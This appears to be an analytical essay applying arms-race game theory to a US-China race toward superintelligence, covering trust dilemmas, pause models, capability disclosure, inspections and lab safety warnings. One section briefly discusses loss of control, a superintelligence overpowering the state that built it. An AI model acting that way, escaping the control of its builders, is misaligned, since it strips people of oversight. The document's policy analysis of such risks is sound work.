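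Forgetting helps restore restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider states that remember only the rival's latest move, as successive governments might. Such a state knows that it is in a conflict but not how the conflict began. The more chances there have been for an accident, the less the state can infer about the rival from the conflict, and eventually a security seeker tries restraint again. With the numbers above, this happens every third round, and at least one side is arming about 19% of the time. If misreadings become ten times rarer, each is so much more alarming that security seekers try restraint again only every 25th round, and the share of rounds with arming falls only to about 12%.

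A rival that reports what it thinks it saw may therefore do more good than one that merely makes fewer mistakes. But an aggressive state would also like to describe its own arming as a response to the other side's actions.

### Who goes first

Strict reciprocity can preserve restraint but can't start it, because if both sides are arming and each copies the other, both go on arming. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in a way of its choosing. It keeps taking small steps for a while even without a response, and takes larger ones if the rival responds. It keeps enough force throughout to retaliate against an attack.

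O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, describes GRIT as a "tit-for-tat tension-reducing procedure", but GRIT differs from tit-for-tat in its persistence at the start. In the same game, leaving errors aside, A loses 1 if it holds back alone for one round. If the rival then reciprocates, A gains mutual restraint from the next round on, worth 9 when valued at the outset. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if there is at least one chance in nine that the rival will respond. A suspicious rival may want to see three such steps first, which raises the required chance to 37%. If the three steps are only half as deep, each loses A a quarter as much, and the required chance falls to about 9%. Small, repeated steps therefore make sense against a suspicious rival, although, as with any costly signal, they can be too small to convince it.

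Downs and Rocke cite a much bolder version that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1985. The United States would take half its nuclear forces out of service by sending half the submarines to the Antarctic, burying half the Minuteman silos under 20 metres of earth and mothballing half the bombers. The Soviet Union would have six weeks to follow, and if it did, the cuts would become permanent. Garwin limited the risk by making the step reversible, instead of keeping each step small as Osgood did.

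### The test ban of 1963

The testing pause that Schelling described lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States did the same within two weeks, an example of strict reciprocity.

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government soon stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. On 2 July, Khrushchev endorsed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. In the autumn, Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat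 to the Soviet Union.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had proposed a plan much like Osgood's, called these months "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and judged that they supported the theory. The sequence does look like GRIT, with a public first step, responses of a different kind, and then larger moves. Kennedy's pledge, however, mixed the two approaches, because the United States moved first without waiting for a promise but would hold back only as long as others did.

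The case is weaker evidence that unilateral steps work than it first appears. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both governments, and they may have been ready to settle anyway. The bargaining wasn't purely tacit either, since Kennedy used the same speech to announce test ban talks in Moscow. The speech may have sped up an agreement that was already within reach.

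The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. This is close to the kind of limit Schelling recommended, a line between one environment and another instead of a cap on the size or number of tests. The treaty also required little restraint, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing and testing weapons underground for decades.

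### Fear when the game goes on

All the calculations about spells of arming assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs. *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard's 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, reintroduces uncertainty about motives by having two governments play Baliga and Sjöström's model of spreading fear over repeated rounds. In each round, both governments decide whether to build a nuclear weapon, and each knows only its own cost of arming. If either ever builds, both build from then on, except for governments so averse to arming that they would rather be unarmed against an armed rival.

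In the single-round model, a government fears being left behind. When the game is repeated, it also fears starting a race that would otherwise never happen. In the earlier example where a government caught unarmed lost 0.9, one government in twenty was aggressive, but a third of all governments armed. If that game is repeated and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, only about 1% of governments arm in the first round, according to Balsgaard's formula. No security seeker starts a race, and four in five aggressive governments also hold back.

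Repetition also reverses the effect of pacifism. In the example, one government in ten would never arm, and lowering the loss from being caught unarmed to 0.5 raises that share to half.

| Governments that would never arm | Share arming if they decide once | Share arming at the start of a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 9% | 3.0% |

When more governments are pacifist, the others have less to fear in a single round. In the repeated game, an aggressive government is also more likely to get away with arming, and this effect is stronger. A pacifist government is safest when its rival can't tell that it is pacifist, so Balsgaard advises states that give up nuclear weapons to make the decision conditional on what others do. The danger is limited, since even when half of all governments are pacifist, far fewer arm than in the single-round game.

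Balsgaard uses the model to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. The model fits that record, but so do explanations based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics or the psychology of leaders, and the thesis doesn't test them against each other. The model also assumes that governments never misread each other's moves. If they did, a single false alarm would start an endless arms race, because the punishment is permanent.

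## Whether a mutual AI slowdown is a problem of trust

Reciprocity can restrain even rivals who would each like to win, because a cheater faces retaliation in later rounds. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent if nobody can punish the winner, and many people expect this to be true of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If they are right, a slowdown by the United States and China depends heavily on whether their race is a stag hunt, in which each would rather see both hold back than win alone, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather win alone.

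### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a mutual AI slowdown is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They don't defend either one, but argue that anyone who accepts both should fear the race, for three reasons.

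The first danger is war, because a project that could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent gives that rival a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Rivals wouldn't be racing unless they understood what superintelligence would do, and the data centres would probably be too big to hide from them. They might hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security gives rivals more reason to attack, because it stops them from stealing the technology.

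Another risk is loss of control, since a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast leap, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

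Their last reason is concentration of power. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried, secret project would also give the public no say. Supporters of an American project usually say it would protect liberal democracy, so this danger undercuts their main reason for racing.

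### How much trust the argument needs

Katzke and Futerman define a trust dilemma as a stag hunt, but their payoff table contradicts that definition if read in the usual way. It prints "2,0" where the row player cooperates and the column player defects. Normally the row player's payoff comes first, so that player would get 2 by cooperating with a defector and only 1 by defecting too. Cooperation would then be best whatever the other side did, and trust wouldn't matter. The table matches the definition only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, with A's payoff first, it should read:

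| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A loses 8 by racing against a rival who would have held back, and 1 by holding back against a rival who races. By the threshold formula from the first section, A needs a trust of only 1/9, or about 11%, to hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But the result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be one half, and if it were above 10, racing would be dominant.

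Another example in the same paper requires far more trust. The United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. If war and the collapse of democratic checks added 30 percentage points to the risk of racing, being 60% sure would be enough. The larger the three dangers are, the stronger the case for a trust dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman don't estimate their size.

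Their assumption that states put survival first also makes it hard for either side to be an aggressive type. But a government that wants only security may still race whatever its rival does if it thinks the dangers of superintelligence are small, and in these models that makes it an aggressive type. A state therefore has to judge both what its rival wants and how dangerous its rival thinks superintelligence is.

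### A model that puts a price on losing control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. A leader and a laggard each choose once between pausing and racing. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
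- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins.

A state that races gains 0.15 in capability, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 ÷ σ. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

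C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1. The entries are values of C.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
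| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | Never | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

So Katzke and Futerman's description holds only for a middle range of how bad a catastrophe would be. Between equally matched sides, the game is a stag hunt if a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that range, each side races whatever the other does, and above it, each pauses whether or not it trusts the other. The range disappears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%.

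A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, two equally matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because a state that races is then less sure that its extra speed will win.

Roussel and colleagues suggest that certainty might encourage a confident leader to race, but their formulas support this only when the lead is short. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and the laggard is racing, which gains it 0.15. With σ at 0.1, the leader races unless C is at least 4.3. With σ at 0.05, it races unless C is at least 11.9, because it can be more certain that pausing would cost it the lead. A leader ahead by 0.3 pauses in both cases, even if C is zero. Confidence in a long lead therefore favours restraint, while a leader with a short lead races if it expects the laggard to race and doesn't think a catastrophe would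 be bad enough to justify pausing.

The model has some odd features. Even when both states "pause", one eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a ban. σ is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it affects only who wins. Both states also face the same known C, so neither has to guess how worried the other is.

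Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a higher C, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how either government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy.

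### The view that racing is dominant

Some people reject the trust dilemma because they think the advantage of developing advanced AI first is too large to give up. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. Roussel and colleagues cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that Alibaba's head had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

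The warning about a unilateral moratorium is compatible with a stag hunt, in which holding back alone is also the worst outcome. It shows only that trust in China is low. An argument that racing is dominant would have to show that the United States should race even if it knew China would stop.

For people who think the risk is low, the race may not be a trust dilemma. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Roussel and colleagues' model can't easily represent this view, because it uses the same figure, 15%, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained. If racing kept its full speed advantage but carried only a 1% risk of catastrophe, equally matched rivals would race whatever the other did unless C was at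 least 38. Someone who expects human extinction might well put C above that, but someone who expects a damaging but recoverable accident would put it lower, and for that person the race is not a trust dilemma.

### What the companies have offered

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of the risk but rejects a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps:

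1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, while the other two steps depend on agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay proposed a law that would bar a much stronger model from helping to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic also delayed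 the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The essays are cheap talk, because a company that meant to race would also want its competitors to slow down. The waiting period and the delay could be costly signals, but small ones. Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In Kydd's model, an aggressive type will imitate restraint that sacrifices so little if it expects much in return. The evaluators may matter more, because outsiders can't otherwise see whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day promise, and in Yoder and Spaniel's model a clean record is better evidence when violations are harder to hide.

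Anthropic's unilateral first step also resembles the opening move in Osgood's GRIT, though Amodei doesn't rely on reciprocity alone. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. A mandate would change the companies' payoffs, so they would need less trust in one another, but it would not bind China.

Other leaders have mostly just talked. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but by early December it had led to no new law or real enforcement.

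Sacks answered Amodei twice. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished and ask for nothing in return. In November, he called the proposed law "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. His charge is the standard objection to a signal that doesn't separate types, since a company that cared only about profit might ask for the same rules. In September, Sacks was in effect asking for a costlier signal, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

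### What the governments have said

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. That would put the United States in the position of the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model that is far enough ahead to pause whatever the laggard does. Lifland thinks the lead is much too short, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to "signal seriousness to China", then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. This would be a costly signal followed by reciprocity, and it is much bolder than anything either government has proposed.

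In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel alone doesn't restrain anyone, but it could support reciprocity by letting one side explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a single misreading could permanently end cooperation when the other side didn't know about it.

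When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

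All of this is talk so far. Xi's appeal reveals little about China's intentions, because a country that is behind would want the country ahead to slow down whether or not it planned to do the same. Talk might still help if each side is mainly unsure of the other's motives, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. If both are mainly unsure how decisive or dangerous superintelligence would be, their situation is closer to the one Acharya and Ramsay studied, where talk often achieved nothing.

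Washington, however, imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the talks, which analysts saw as a strain on the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking China's cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, these two aims partly conflict. A wider lead makes it safer for the leader to pause but gives the laggard more reason to race. As the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, the minimum harm from catastrophe at which the laggard will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.7.

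## Races in which capabilities are hidden

Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause assumes that both countries know who is ahead and by how much, but real rivals often have to guess. Letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes a race safer in some models but makes both sides more reckless in others. Inspections and public warnings could supply the missing information, but they also carry risks.

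### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues set out the basic model in their 2013 report, which became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first advanced AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
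4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster that affects everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between the teams if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is therefore as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

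Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.005, which adds at most 0.005 to the team's expected payoff. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team can gain by cutting safety, so both take full precautions and there is no disaster.

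When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut more corners on safety, because lower safety hurts a team only if it wins and a weak team seldom wins. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but if both teams are weak, the winner will have low safety. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between the teams' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it took full precautions, its rival could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. So the leader lowers its safety to 0.3. The rival could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible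 gaps, the risk is 42%.

The table gives the risk of disaster for this example and three others.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capability known | Only one's own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers. A dangerous race between two teams requires both to be weak when capabilities are private, but only requires them to be close in capability when capabilities are public. Close matches stay fairly common even when skill matters a great deal. In the third row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little, public capabilities are safer than private ones.

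In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to being ignorant of their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their own models now know more about their capability, so the comparison between the last two columns matters more.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three conditions. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to study a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner must donate half, and the firms regard money going to the chosen causes as 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56 and the 42% risk falls to 25%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning one another's capabilities.

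### When a small lead does not settle the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by L, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × L)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, 65% when it is 6 and over 99% when it is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' race.

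When capability is private, each state knows its own capability and only the range its rival's falls in. A more capable state chooses more safety. The race is never safer than one in which neither state knows its own capability or its rival's.

Making capabilities public reduces the risk of disaster when it reveals a wide gap between states, and can increase it when it reveals a narrow one. In a race with m at 6 and enmity at 0.9, if two states learn that they are exactly equal, each sets its safety at 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63%. If they learn that one is ahead by 1, the leader takes full precautions and wins 85% of the time. The laggard cuts its safety to about 0.3, but it wins so rarely that the overall risk is 10%.

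Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness (m). With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Equal rivals who can see each other respond strongly to a change in m. Their safety is 2 ÷ (m × enmity), so it rises from 0.37 to 0.56 as m falls from 6 to 4, and they take full precautions once m falls to about 2.2. States that can't see each other adjust more gradually as m falls, because each still has to worry that it is behind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) summarize the finding in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, writing that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

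The size of that exception varies with μ. For a perfectly decisive race with the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private, so openness does almost no harm. If μ is 2 instead, the risk is 38% when capabilities are public and 30% when they are private. Knowing how decisive the race is would therefore not be enough to decide whether to publish capabilities.

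Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's example of harmful openness is Sputnik, the first satellite. Its launch in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he now sped it up, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later.

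Both cases show information changing the pace of a race, but neither shows much about safety, which the model is meant to explain. The missile case also involved a bluff, and the model doesn't allow bluffing. The atomic bomb is a better case for the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb would work, and the Manhattan Project put speed first.

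If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities will help most early on, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and may become dangerous near the end of the race. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about AI, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. Progress has been rapid since, and their case for openness weakens as progress becomes more predictable.

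In these models, a laggard is dangerous even when its position is public, because a wide gap is safe only if the leader is cautious. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe actions and unsafe ones that moved them along faster, and those who fell behind took more risks. However, an unsafe player in the experiment risked only its own setback, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone.

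A leader can offer a laggard benefits to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether both sides would keep to such a pact depends on the gap between them, and Jensen and colleagues note that it fails if they are too close. The two sides would therefore have to find out how large the gap is, and the leader would need a way to check that the laggard had stopped.

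### What inspectors see besides weapons

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is about such checks. It starts from the puzzle that states seldom agree to let inspectors go wherever they like, even though this would let a state prove that it is complying with an agreement and would cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. If inspectors would catch any cheating at once, neither side would need to trust the other.

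In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A might respond by arming or attacking. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that A notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that a deal saves the two sides, G is what B would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B will comply if

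[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.2, S is 1.5, G is 5 and k is 0.1, A must be able to notice at least half of B's unsuccessful efforts. If the weapon were worth half as much to B, noticing 8% of those efforts would be enough. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

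Inspections also reveal other things, such as where B keeps its forces and how well it guards them. At some level of access, A would learn so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The security requirement is that inspections stay below that level. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

the least access that would deter B from cheating ≤ the most access that would not tempt A to attack.

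If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit and a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the other secrets that B keeps in the same places. States avoid this obstacle when they can monitor each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have needed, partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

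Iraq is their clearest case of failure. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but Saddam also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

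Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted inspections, since recordings captured after the invasion show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The claim that this would have prevented the war is more speculative, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States might have wanted a different government anyway.

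Careful design can ease the trade-off. In early talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to argue that two features of a technology worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more when the technology is used across much of a country's economy and armed forces. AI has both features, so they think a general agreement to limit it is unlikely. They are more hopeful about an agreement covering only superintelligence,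 because the dangers of that race could justify imperfect verification.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that many of the ideal technical tools for checking compliance don't exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, these inspections also reveal the most. Both governments and companies may object to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, and recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters.

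### Warnings that also advertise progress

A laboratory can also reveal its capabilities without meaning to. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which a warning alerts defenders to a danger and also signals to competitors that the sender may be pulling ahead.

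In the model, a laboratory sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and advanced laboratories find it more often. The laboratory can publish a warning, which helps defenders, or stay silent. Its rival sees any warning but not how advanced the laboratory is, and chooses whether to speed up. A warning makes speeding up less attractive because it reveals a danger. But it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, which makes speeding up more attractive because the rival has more to gain by catching up.

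Suppose speeding up raises the rival's payoff by 10 if the laboratory is advanced and by nothing otherwise. It also lowers its payoff by 3, and by another 3 in added risk once the danger is confirmed. The rival will then speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Call this threshold u, and let q be the share of advanced laboratories among all those that find a danger. Ding's main condition is that warnings sometimes make the rival speed up if q is greater than u, and never do otherwise.

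Let q be 70%. If every laboratory that found a danger published it, the rival would always speed up. But an advanced laboratory loses 3 when that happens and a less advanced one loses only 1, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. If the rival responded to every warning, so few of the remaining warnings would come from advanced laboratories that responding would no longer pay. In equilibrium the rival speeds up after only some warnings, with probability

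b ÷ [H + (1 − q)u(H − L) ÷ (q − u)], up to a maximum of 1.

Here b is the laboratory's benefit from issuing a warning, and H and L are the losses of 3 and 1. The expression in square brackets equals 6.6, so if b is 4, the rival speeds up 61% of the time. Ding assumes that the cost of preparing a warning is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish a warning. A published warning has a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which is exactly the rival's threshold.

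A government might want to reward laboratories for warning about dangers they find. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points. A laboratory finds a danger one time in five, and the last column of the table shows the effect on accident risk before anyone knows whether it will find one.

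| Subsidy for warning | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

With no subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it issues a warning only if it expects better defences to outweigh any danger from its rival's response. A subsidy weakens this safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to warn. Small subsidies still help, but larger ones provoke the rival more than they help defenders, and in this example the best subsidy is 1.725. Someone checking the quality of published warnings would not notice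 the harm, because in the first three rows a warning is always 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory.

In the last row, laboratories can also warn defenders privately instead of publicly. A private warning reaches fewer defenders and lowers the chance of an accident by only 2 points. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately. The rival still judges a public warning 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory, but it speeds up much less often, because even a small risk of provoking it is now enough to make advanced laboratories prefer a private warning. Defenders learn of more dangers, and accident risk falls more than six times as far as it did with the same subsidy and only public warnings.

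In the same example, a rule requiring every laboratory to publish any danger it found would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, because the rival would speed up every time. A rule requiring private reports through the same narrow channel would lower the risk by 0.4 points. Both figures assume that private reports never leak and that neither rule discourages laboratories from looking for dangers.

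These numbers are illustrative, and it is unclear how often real warnings have this effect. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. But the programme had existed since February, and Ding says that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test results for the model, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. There is better evidence that rivals react to news of progress in general. OpenAI says it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

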